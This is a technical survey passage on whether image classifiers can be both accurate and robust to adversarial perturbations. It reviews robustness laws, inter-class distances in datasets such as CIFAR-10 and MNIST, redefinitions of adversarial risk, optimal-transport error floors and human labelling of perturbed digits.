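Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, prove a related law for networks with bounded weights that fit randomly labelled data. A two-layer network with $k$ hidden neurons that fits $n$ examples must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$, so a smooth fit needs about one neuron per example. For deeper networks, the lower bound can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, and about $\log n$ layers are enough that it no longer rules out a smooth fit, though this doesn't show that deep networks are smooth.

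*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the isoperimetry assumption about the distribution and requires only that inputs lie within a bounded region. The lower bound then falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$. Without isoperimetry, a smooth function need not be nearly constant, so the factor $\sqrt{d}$ disappears. In the CIFAR-10 example with 10 million parameters, $\sqrt{n/p}$ is 0.07. For some kinds of data, a robust model may therefore need only about as many parameters as there are examples, and the claim that robust models must be $d$ times larger depends on isoperimetry.

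Wu and colleagues also prove that a model with any number of parameters that fits noisy data below the noise level must have $L$ at least of order $n^{1/d}$, because more examples have to share the same bounded space as $n$ grows. They conclude that very large datasets can hurt robustness and suggest that using fewer examples may sometimes help. This advice hardly applies to images, because with 3,072 features, doubling the data raises $n^{1/d}$ by about 0.02%. The effect becomes important only when the number of examples is exponential in the number of features.

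They also prove nearly the reverse. For some distributions, any learner restricted to smooth functions needs exponentially many examples to predict well on new data. The two results are compatible because the first is about fitting the noise in a given training set and the second is about learning the underlying rule.

### How far the robust boundary moves

By Nakkiran's argument, the trade-off should shrink if the classifier can take any form. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson measure how much of the trade-off can remain even then. For two-class problems with a known distribution, they compare the Bayes-optimal classifier with the classifier that has the lowest worst-case risk.

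Their measure is the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to the same class, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other. The bound of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the previous section limits this distance within any bounded part of the input space, even if the Bayes-optimal boundary has corners. If the boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. Simple examples suggest that neither rate can be improved.

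The loss of accuracy depends on which inputs lie between two boundaries as well as on how far apart the boundaries are. In the earlier example with unequal Gaussian classes, the best cut without an adversary is at 0.69. A budget of 0.1 moves it by 0.08, to 0.77, but adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the standard risk, because inputs between the two cuts are rare and their two possible labels are nearly equally likely. A budget of 0.5 moves the cut by 0.69 and adds 2.5 points, so the distance is about nine times as large and the loss more than fifty times as large. Conversely, a small shift could greatly reduce accuracy if many inputs with clear labels lay close to the boundary.

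The theorem also assumes that both classes have continuous densities, that inputs can occur everywhere, and that the more likely class becomes steadily more likely farther from the boundary. Classes of photographs may have an empty gap between them, which would violate these conditions. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to the number of features, so the bound may be too loose to be informative for photographs.

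Morris, Murray and Stinson extend the result to finite data, but their theorem requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With ten features and a budget of 0.1, that is between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ examples. Unrestricted classifiers may lose little when the distribution is known, but the theorem does not show that they can be learned from a realistic number of images.

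### Which of these results could apply to photographs

The theorems rely on quite different conditions, and some of the conditions are much more plausible for image classifiers than others.

| Result | Does it need label noise? | Must the model fit its training data? | Role of the number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, Gaussian classes | No | No | Robust learning needs about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ |
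| Raghunathan and colleagues | No | Yes, exactly | Trade-off ends when examples cover every direction |
| Javanmard and colleagues, unlimited data | Yes, for budgets below 0.80 | No | Trade-off remains with any number |
| Prach and Lampert | No | No | Robust learning needs exponentially many |
| Nakkiran | No | No | Trade-off remains with any number for simple models |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Yes | Yes, below the noise level | Required model size grows with the number |
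| Morris, Murray and Stinson, finite data | Classes must overlap | No | Guarantee needs exponentially many |

Noise and close fitting are both realistic. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled, and large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly. But a wrong label in a dataset is different from real uncertainty about what a photograph shows. If nearly every photograph has one correct label, the trade-off that Javanmard and colleagues describe for unlimited data should be small for photographs. The mechanism of Raghunathan and colleagues needs no noise, and it is the only one in the table that explains how a shortage of data alone can make a robust model less accurate on unaltered inputs. However, their proof covers linear regression, and its extension to neural networks is an analogy supported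 by experiments.

The exponential results fit the measurements poorly. In Prach and Lampert's construction with 23 features, doubling the training set from 50,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the limit on robust accuracy only from 50.6% to 51.2%. On CIFAR-10, they found that each doubling added about five points. Real images evidently have rules that a network can learn gradually, so a shortage of data is a plausible cause of the trade-off, and one that more data could ease.

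## The view that accuracy and robustness are compatible

More data can remove the trade-off only if an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues argue that one does, using a short proof and measured distances between images of different classes. A second group attributes part of the trade-off to the definition of worst-case risk.

### A robust classifier for separated classes

Suppose that any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. Let $d_+(x)$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest member of the positive class, and $d_-(x)$ the distance to the nearest member of the negative class. Yang and colleagues define the score

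$$s(x) = \frac{d_-(x) - d_+(x)}{2r}$$

and classify by its sign, which amounts to choosing the nearer class.

Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes its distance to either class by at most $t$, by the triangle inequality. The numerator therefore changes by at most $2t$ and the score by at most $t/r$, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. On a positive data point, $d_+$ is 0 and $d_-$ is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. On a negative data point, it is at most −1. Moving a data point by less than $r$ changes the score by less than 1 and cannot reverse its sign. The classifier's standard risk is therefore zero, as is its worst-case risk for any budget below $r$.

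In the earlier problem with inputs at +1 and −1, $r$ is 1 and the formula gives $s(x) = x$, clipped to the range from −1 to +1. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the class nearest to the input.

The artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet the condition, because its normal distributions overlap and its one robust feature does not always match the label.

### How far apart the images are

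Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes drawn from ImageNet. The theorem applies if the smallest distance is more than twice the budget.

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
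|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass after excluding three SVHN images and a few from Restricted ImageNet, mostly duplicates with different labels. The perturbation budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the dataset would also pass at 4/255.

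These distances are between samples, and the smallest one can fall but not rise as a dataset grows, so it puts no lower limit on the distance between the classes themselves. Yang and colleagues concede this, but reply that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none, and that high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on those test sets.

Rare close pairs would indeed do little harm. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, replace strict separation with the share of inputs that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal classifier's decision boundary. Call this share $\Phi(\varepsilon)$. If $f^*$ is the Bayes-optimal classifier and $h$ has the lowest possible worst-case risk, then

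$$R(h) \le R_\varepsilon(h) \le R_\varepsilon(f^*) \le R(f^*) + \Phi(\varepsilon).$$

The last step holds because the adversary can add errors only near the boundary. If 1% of photographs lie close enough to the boundary to be affected, the most robust classifier loses at most one percentage point of standard accuracy.

It is harder to establish whether close pairs are rare. The test compares each picture only with 50,000 training images, not with every possible picture of another class. The $\ell_\infty$ norm also makes separation easy, because two CIFAR-10 pictures are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by 54 of the 255 steps.

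A control experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how weak the theorem's condition is. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.125, still twice what the theorem requires. The theorem therefore guarantees a perfectly robust classifier for those images, even though nobody could predict the random label of a new image. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the true labels give larger minimum distances than the random ones, which is some evidence of real structure. But the average distance from a test image to the nearest differently labelled training image was almost the same, at 0.479 with the true labels and 0.475 with random ones.

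### A classifier that exists may be hard to build

Those averages also suggest that the constructed classifier would generalise badly. With random labels, about nine in ten images have a different label from a given image, including most of those that show the same kind of object. If a picture's nearest neighbour usually belonged to its own class and was much closer than any other picture, random labels would have cut the average distance sharply. The average did not fall sharply, so $\ell_\infty$ distance is a poor indicator of what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. The proof avoids this difficulty by using the distance to the whole class, which includes every picture the classifier will be given, whereas an engineer has only the training images.

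Yang and colleagues addressed a narrower question, whether an ordinary neural network can represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate. They trained networks with access to the test images and reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. They call this access an unfair advantage and offer the networks only as proof that such classifiers exist. The result shows that standard networks are complex enough to handle those 10,000 images, but not that they can learn to be robust and accurate on new ones.

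Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, reply to Yang and colleagues with a theorem about the network size that robustness requires. A network needs at most about $Nd$ parameters to classify $N$ separated training examples robustly, where $d$ is the number of features. But it may need exponentially many in $d$ to classify two whole classes robustly, even if the classes are well separated and a flat boundary divides them perfectly.

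Their construction resembles the one in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Both put arbitrary labels on a grid of points and add one feature that reveals the label until an adversary erases it, but theirs limits the size of the network instead of the number of examples. With 20 features, counting the added one, and five possible values for each of the other 19, the grid has about 19 trillion points, and a robust network has to store their labels. The number of arbitrary labels a network can store grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network has to be enormous.

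This is a worst case, and photographs may be far more structured. If the data lie on a surface with $k$ dimensions, Li and colleagues prove that the necessary size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. They cite an estimate that MNIST digits have about 10 dimensions, although each image has 784 pixels. For 10 dimensions and the distance of 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured, the formula for the minimum size, without its unknown constant, gives less than one parameter, so it is no real obstacle for MNIST. Separation alone therefore guarantees very little, but the theorem doesn't show that real images are hard to classify robustly.

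### What current training methods produce

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, something else must explain why training doesn't produce it. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods by accuracy and local Lipschitz constant. They estimated the constant by searching within the perturbation budget around each test image for the point where the network's outputs changed most relative to the distance from the image, then averaging these ratios over the test set.

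Two of the methods change the loss without training on attacked images. Gradient regularisation penalises a loss that is steep at the training images, and locally linear regularisation penalises one that curves near them. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains on unaltered images but adds a penalty if the network's output differs on an altered copy. The version of robust self-training in this comparison used no unlabelled images, so it lacked the ingredient on which Raghunathan and colleagues rely. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031:

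| Training method | Local Lipschitz constant | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 95 | 91.4% | 22.1% | 26.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 29 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| Robust self-training | 24 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 85.3% |
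| TRADES (strong penalty) | 13 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |

The most robust networks are also the smoothest, as we would expect from the theorem. But smoothness alone is not enough, because robustness also depends on the margin, which the local constant does not measure. Gradient regularisation made the network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but with half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularisation produced a smoother network than a weak TRADES penalty did, with a local constant of 887 compared with 2,145, but its robust accuracy was lower, at 62.1% compared with 79.9%.

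Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to two faults. Some methods fail to make the network smooth near the data, and those that do make it smooth generalise poorly. Poor generalisation accounts for nearly all the lost standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly, about the same as the ordinary network, and was less accurate only on test images.

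They tested whether dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, could repair this. It helped a great deal on SVHN, where TRADES with a medium penalty rose from 91.9% to 94.1% in standard accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% in robust accuracy. The ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the standard accuracy of TRADES only from 85.6% to 86.4%, more than seven points below the ordinary network, and dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network.

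On MNIST, the larger of two networks gained robustness without losing standard accuracy. It reached 99.6% standard and 98.7% robust accuracy with TRADES, compared with 99.5% and 86.0% after ordinary training. The same strong TRADES penalty lowered the smaller network's standard accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%.

The experiments support the claim that poor generalisation causes much of the loss, but they do not show that better training methods would reduce it more than extra data would. Raghunathan and colleagues would also predict that a network trained on too few examples fits its training images and fails on new ones. The same pattern is consistent with the account of Tsipras and colleagues, because a network can memorise the labels of training images that have no robust cues.

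### Counting only the changes that keep the label

All of this assumes the usual definition of worst-case risk, under which an altered input keeps its original label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that this rule creates an illusory trade-off.

Their definition brings in a base classifier $g$, which stands for the correct answer at every point. For photographs, $g$ could be human judgement. A perturbation $\delta$ within the budget counts against a model $f$ only if three things are true:

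$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x+\delta) = g(x), \qquad f(x+\delta) \ne g(x).$$

The new adversarial risk is the share of inputs that the model gets right, but would get wrong after some perturbation that leaves the correct answer unchanged. It leaves out errors on unaltered inputs, which standard risk already counts.

Suppose the base classifier $g$ is Bayes-optimal. A model $f$ that agrees with $g$ everywhere then has the lowest possible standard risk. Its adversarial risk is zero, because the second and third conditions contradict each other when $f = g$. The model therefore minimises both risks, so there is no trade-off. In the earlier example with stripes as wide as the budget, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a worst-case risk of 1 but an adversarial risk of 0.

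Suggala and colleagues also find that the old definition gives the same answer if the Bayes-optimal classifier never changes its prediction within $\varepsilon$ of any input that can occur. This condition is weaker than the separation condition of Yang and colleagues because it allows noisy labels. In one experiment, the inputs filled two squares with a gap of 2 between them, and 30% of the labels in each square were wrong. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets up to 1, training against the old worst-case risk still gave a standard risk of 0.3, the lowest possible. Label noise caused a trade-off in the regression problems of earlier sections, but it need not cause one in classification if the regions with different most likely labels are far enough apart.

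Suggala and colleagues prove that, without such a gap, a conflict appears once training puts enough weight on the boundary error. In the first section's example of a cut at 0.5 with a budget of 0.05, moving the cut to 0.45 lowers the boundary error from 0.10 to 0.05 but raises standard risk from 0 to 0.05. That is an improvement only if the boundary error counts for more than standard risk. Ordinary worst-case risk weights them equally, so it is 0.10 for both cuts.

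Whether the new definition removes the trade-off or only leaves it unmeasured depends on what the label describes. In the tumour example, the standard rule has an adversarial risk of zero if $g$ is that rule. But tampering with a scan does not change whether the patient has a tumour, and the adversary can still cause a wrong diagnosis in the 9.6% of cases that make up the rule's boundary error. The old definition is therefore the useful one here, as it is for the tampered sensor. The new definition suits labels that describe only what a picture shows.

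Even under the redefined adversarial risk, an accurate classifier can lack robustness. Suppose one feature has mean +3 or −3 depending on the class, 10,000 others are pure noise, and all have standard deviation 1. The best rule uses only the first feature and is right 99.9% of the time. A linear score with weight 3 on that feature and 0.01 on each of the others is right 99.8% of the time. But an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of 0.18 can shift this score by 18 through the noise features alone, which reverses its answer on more than 99% of inputs without changing the correct answer. Suggala and colleagues prove more generally that low standard risk does not guarantee low adversarial risk, so adversarial training still has a purpose.

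A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes a Bayes-optimal base classifier. If $g$ is a person who is less accurate than the best possible model, accuracy and robustness conflict again, as Suggala and colleagues acknowledge. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that this is the case for some image benchmarks.

Chowdhury and Urner propose a related definition in which the budget varies from input to input. A model must keep its prediction constant around an input only as far as the Bayes-optimal classifier does. They acknowledge that this risk is not straightforward to estimate from data, since it depends on the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is unknown. They instead surround each training example with a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest example of another class.

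### Letting the model's confidence change

Training usually uses probabilities as well as labels, so accuracy and robustness can conflict even where the correct label is constant. Suppose a clear picture is a cat with probability 0.95, and a slightly blurred copy within the budget is a cat with probability 0.70. "Cat" is the best answer for both. But the usual training objective compares the model's output on the blurred copy with the probabilities for the clear one, so it penalises the correct value of 0.70.

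Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, call this an overcorrection towards smoothness. Let $p(x)$ be the true label probabilities at $x$, $q(x)$ the model's, and $D$ a measure of the distance between them. The usual goal and their replacement, named SCORE, are

$$M = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x), q(x')\big)\Big], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x'), q(x')\big)\Big],$$

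where $x'$ ranges over the points within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A model with exactly the right probabilities everywhere has $S = 0$, so the most accurate model is also the most robust.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered picture, so a training program cannot minimise $S$ directly. Pang and colleagues bound it instead. Let $C$ be the value of $M$ for the true probabilities, which measures how much they change within the budget. If $D$ obeys the triangle inequality, then

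$$|M - C| \le S \le M + C.$$

Lowering $M$ therefore helps at first, because it lowers the upper bound on $S$. Once $M$ falls below $C$, the lower bound starts to rise, and the model becomes smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, $S$ began to increase roughly when $M$ fell below that value.

The usual measure of error in training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not obey the triangle inequality. Measures that do obey it trained poorly, so Pang and colleagues chose the squared error, for which a similar bound holds. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

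| Test | Standard accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network, TRADES | 81.5% → 83.8% | 49.1% → 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large network, 1 million generated images | 86.9% → 89.0% | 63.6% → 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, large network, 1 million generated images | 60.5% → 65.6% | 33.5% → 33.1% |

Pang and colleagues report these gains in the usual robust accuracy, so the gains don't come merely from changing the definition of robustness. They assume that the most probable label stays the same within the budget, which makes their definition and the usual one give identical scores under 0-1 loss. This assumption also limits what the redefinition can explain. If labels never change within the budget, the Bayes-optimal classifier already minimises both the standard and the robust 0-1 risk, and the conflict lies in the loss used for training.

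It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the squared error. In the tests with generated images, Pang and colleagues compared their networks with another group's and varied the weight of the TRADES penalty. On a medium-sized network, squared error with a weight of 6 gave a standard accuracy of 86.6%, only 0.7 points above the other group's network. Reducing the weight to 3 raised standard accuracy to 88.6% with almost no change in robust accuracy. Even the large network, at 89.0%, is nearly five points less accurate than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited.

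## Do real images allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust?

Tsipras and colleagues doubt that any classifier can be both accurate and robust on some image datasets, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues think that such classifiers exist. We can test this by calculating how well the best possible classifier could do against an adversary on real images. For small budgets, we can already work this out for the images in Yang and colleagues' datasets from the distances they measured between images of different classes. For larger budgets, some images of different classes are so close together that any classifier must make errors, and we have to count them.

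### Images that an adversary can make identical

Two images with different labels conflict if the adversary can alter both into the same image. A classifier gives that image only one label, so the adversary can make it misclassify at least one of the two. Under the usual norms, two images with different labels conflict exactly when they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, because the point halfway between them is then within $\varepsilon$ of both.

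Suppose a dataset has four cats, C1 to C4, and four dogs, D1 to D4, and the conflicting pairs are C1–D1, C1–D2, C2–D2 and C3–D2. If each conflicting pair is an edge in a graph, a matching is a set of edges with no image in common. The largest matching here has two edges, for example C1–D1 and C2–D2. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one image wrong in each of these two pairs, so its error rate is at least 2/8, or 25%.

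Every conflict involves C1 or D2, so a classifier can reach this floor by giving up on those two images. No two of the other six conflict, so the classifier can correctly label everything within $\varepsilon$ of each one. With two classes, the König–Egerváry theorem guarantees that the fewest images a classifier must give up on equals the size of the largest matching.

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal extend this result from finite datasets to distributions. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here, turning an image of one class into an image of the other costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. If $C_\varepsilon$ is the lowest possible average cost and the classes are equally common, then

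$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1 - C_\varepsilon}{2},$$

where the minimum is over all classifiers. In the example, the cheapest plan pairs two cats with dogs they conflict with and the other two cats with the remaining dogs. The average cost is 0.5, which again gives a floor of 0.25.

A classifier can reach the floor without losing any standard accuracy. If C1 is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every dog, it lies outside the regions that the classifier has to label "dog", so the classifier can still label the unaltered C1 correctly. The same is true of D2 if it is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every cat. A conflict can force an error on an unaltered image only if the two images are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, which is half the distance at which they start to conflict.

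### Two classes of real images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the floor for classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, using 2,000 training images from each class. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They also adversarially trained networks for the same tasks and attacked them on the same images. When the goal was ordinary accuracy, the networks could reach 99.9% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

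Under $\ell_2$ budgets, the trained networks made more errors than the lower bound requires. The gap widened as the budget grew and was largest on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger than measured, since the attacks may have missed some errors. Training did not converge at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because so many altered images end up near the boundary. Conflicts between images cannot be the cause on CIFAR-10, because later calculations for the whole training set give a floor of zero even at a budget of 2. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that the adversary needs a much larger budget to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, and they infer that its classes are better separated. Part of the difference comes from image size. A CIFAR-10 picture has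 about four times as many values as an MNIST digit, so changing every value by the same amount gives an $\ell_2$ length about twice as large.

Under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the floor on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was zero at nearly every budget tested. At 0.5 it reached 50%, because an adversary with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 the floor rose above zero only at budgets over 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times the usual 8/255. For all ten classes together, the smallest distance found by Yang and colleagues implies that no two differently labelled training images conflict at budgets below 27/255.

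At the usual perturbation budgets, a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the images in these datasets. This favours the views of Raghunathan and Yang over that of Tsipras, provided that the datasets are representative of other images.

### More than two classes

With three classes, counting conflicting pairs is no longer enough to find the minimum error. Suppose an adversary can turn any two of a cat, a dog and a fox into the same image, but not all three. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels for each shared image is right half the time on each animal, so the minimum error is 50%. If the adversary can turn all three into one image, the probabilities of labeling each animal correctly cannot add up to more than 1, so the minimum error rises to 67%.

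*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general calculation. Each image has a probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. For every group of images from different classes that the adversary can make identical, these probabilities must add up to at most 1. A linear program then finds the highest average these constraints allow.

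The number of groups grows very quickly, but large groups have little effect on the floor. For CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and including them did not change the floor computed from pairs alone. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) used 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that pairs and groups of three gave nearly identical floors as long as the floor was below 30%. Leaving out large groups can only lower the computed floor, so it is still valid.

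With more classes, the error of trained models is far above the floor. Dai and colleagues trained networks with TRADES to tell CIFAR-10's planes, birds and ships apart. At a budget where the floor was close to zero, the networks still got nearly 60% of the attacked *training* images wrong, not much better than the 67% expected from guessing. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest tested. Removing the images that even the best classifier must get wrong under attack did not help either. At a budget of 3, it raised the error over the whole training set from 57% to 64%.

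Networks with guaranteed robustness were also far from the floor. The best certified models on a public leaderboard had these error rates for all ten classes:

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ budget | Certified error | Floor on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | about 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | about 0% |

Certified error can overstate true error, so the failure of the TRADES networks is stronger evidence. A shortage of data cannot explain it, because these networks fail on the images they trained on, and a shortage of data makes a model fail on new ones. The failure points to the training method or the form of the network, as Yang and colleagues and Nakkiran would expect. However, these budgets are at least twice the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, adversarially trained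 networks do fit most CIFAR-10 training images robustly, and the main obstacle is generalisation.

Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log q$ when the model gives the true label a probability of $q$. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) computes floors for this loss too. The constraints on the probabilities are the same as before, but the classifier now minimises the average of $-\log q$. In the example with four cats and four dogs, the best classifier gives D2 a probability of 1/3 so that C2 and C3 can each have 2/3. C1 and D1 get 1/2 each, and the other three images get 1. The floor is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for 0-1 loss. The 0-1 floor is also valid for cross-entropy, but it is too low to be a good target for a network trained on that loss.

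### Why a sample can understate the floor

All these floors apply to finite sets of images, and the floor for the full distribution is usually higher. The worst-case error of the most robust classifier for the full distribution, averaged over many random samples, equals its true worst-case risk. On each sample, another classifier may do better by exploiting the gaps between the sampled images, so the sample's floor is at most the first classifier's error on that sample. On average, therefore, a sample's floor cannot exceed the true one.

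The lowest robust error achievable on a training set can be far below the lowest achievable on the underlying distribution. For the CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues labelled at random, the training-set minimum is zero at 8/255, but the true minimum is 90% even without an adversary, because the labels are random across ten classes.

Dai and colleagues measured the effect of sample size for the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST, under $\ell_2$ budgets:

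| Budget | Floor with 1,000 images per class | Floor with the full training set (about 6,000 per class) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% |
| 3.0 | 8.77% | 10.98% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% |

The sixfold increase in data more than doubled the floor at a budget of 2 but raised it by only about an eighth at 3.5. The floor rises most at small budgets because conflicts there depend on unusually close pairs, which a small sample is likely to miss. Still, the floor at a budget of 2 stayed below half a percent. Conflicts at that budget include pairs up to 4 apart, so very few of these digits are close enough to force errors on unaltered images at a budget of 2 or even 3.

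Extrapolating to all possible images is much harder, because the number of examples needed to estimate the floor reliably can grow exponentially with the number of features (Dohmatob, 2020, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*). A floor of zero on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images therefore fits the views of Raghunathan and Yang but does not refute Tsipras's.

### Floors from the shape of the distribution

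Dohmatob also derives floors that need only a few facts about the two classes. Suppose that at most a share $\alpha(t)$ of each class lies further than $t$ from the centre of that class, and that the two centres are a distance $D$ apart. Then for any budget $\varepsilon \ge D$ and equally common classes,

$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f) \;\ge\; \frac12 - \alpha\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - D}{2}\right).$$

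If two images, one from each class, are both within $(\varepsilon - D)/2$ of their class centres, they are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and the adversary can turn one into the other. As $\varepsilon$ grows, this becomes true of almost every such pair, and even the best classifier can do little better than guess.

The bound is very general, but it can be weak. One example is a pair of Gaussian classes with 1,000 features, a standard deviation of 0.05 in each feature, and centres 0.1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With Dohmatob's estimate of $\alpha$ for Gaussian data, the theorem gives a floor of 42% at a budget of 0.55 and no floor at budgets below about 0.5. But an adversary with a budget of 0.05 can shift both centres to their midpoint, which makes the two distributions identical, so the true floor at that budget is 50%.

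A second bound uses the Wasserstein distance $W_p$ between the classes:

$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f) \;\ge\; \frac12\left[1 - \left(\frac{W_p}{\varepsilon}\right)^p\right].$$

If the order-1 distance is 5 and the budget is 10, any classifier must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. The bound is positive only when the budget exceeds the distance. Dai and colleagues measured the average $\ell_2$ distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class and found that it ranged from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. Turning one class into another requires moving its images at least that far on average, so on this dataset the bound sets no positive minimum error for budgets below 8.2, which is more than sixteen times the usual 0.5. Dohmatob's theorems prove that robustness must fail at some budget, but they do not show that a trade-off is unavoidable at the budgets researchers use.

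### When the change alters what people see

Every lower bound so far assumes that an altered image keeps its original label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how often people still choose the original label when an image has been deliberately altered to change their answer. Their program took an MNIST digit, searched for the most similar digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the first towards the second as far as the limit on the perturbation allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

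| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Success rate, program | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People did not give any of the ordinary digits a new label. When the program could change a limited number of pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55% of digits, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels.

A model that keeps its answer through such a change is too robust, which Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance. They tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's labels 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The robustness proof was correct, but it guaranteed an answer that people would consider wrong.

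Undefended networks did better here. On the digits that the program had successfully changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave people's new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. These percentages come from only a few dozen images. But in a series of networks, agreement with people also fell as the training budget rose, starting at budgets below 0.1.

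Tramèr and colleagues explain that excessive invariance does not lower accuracy on the MNIST test set because the dataset contains only centred, tidy digits, without the shapes that fall between them. Tidying also creates cues that are more robust than the digit itself. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, even under perturbations with a budget of 0.4, although it does not define an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits weakened such cues and improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

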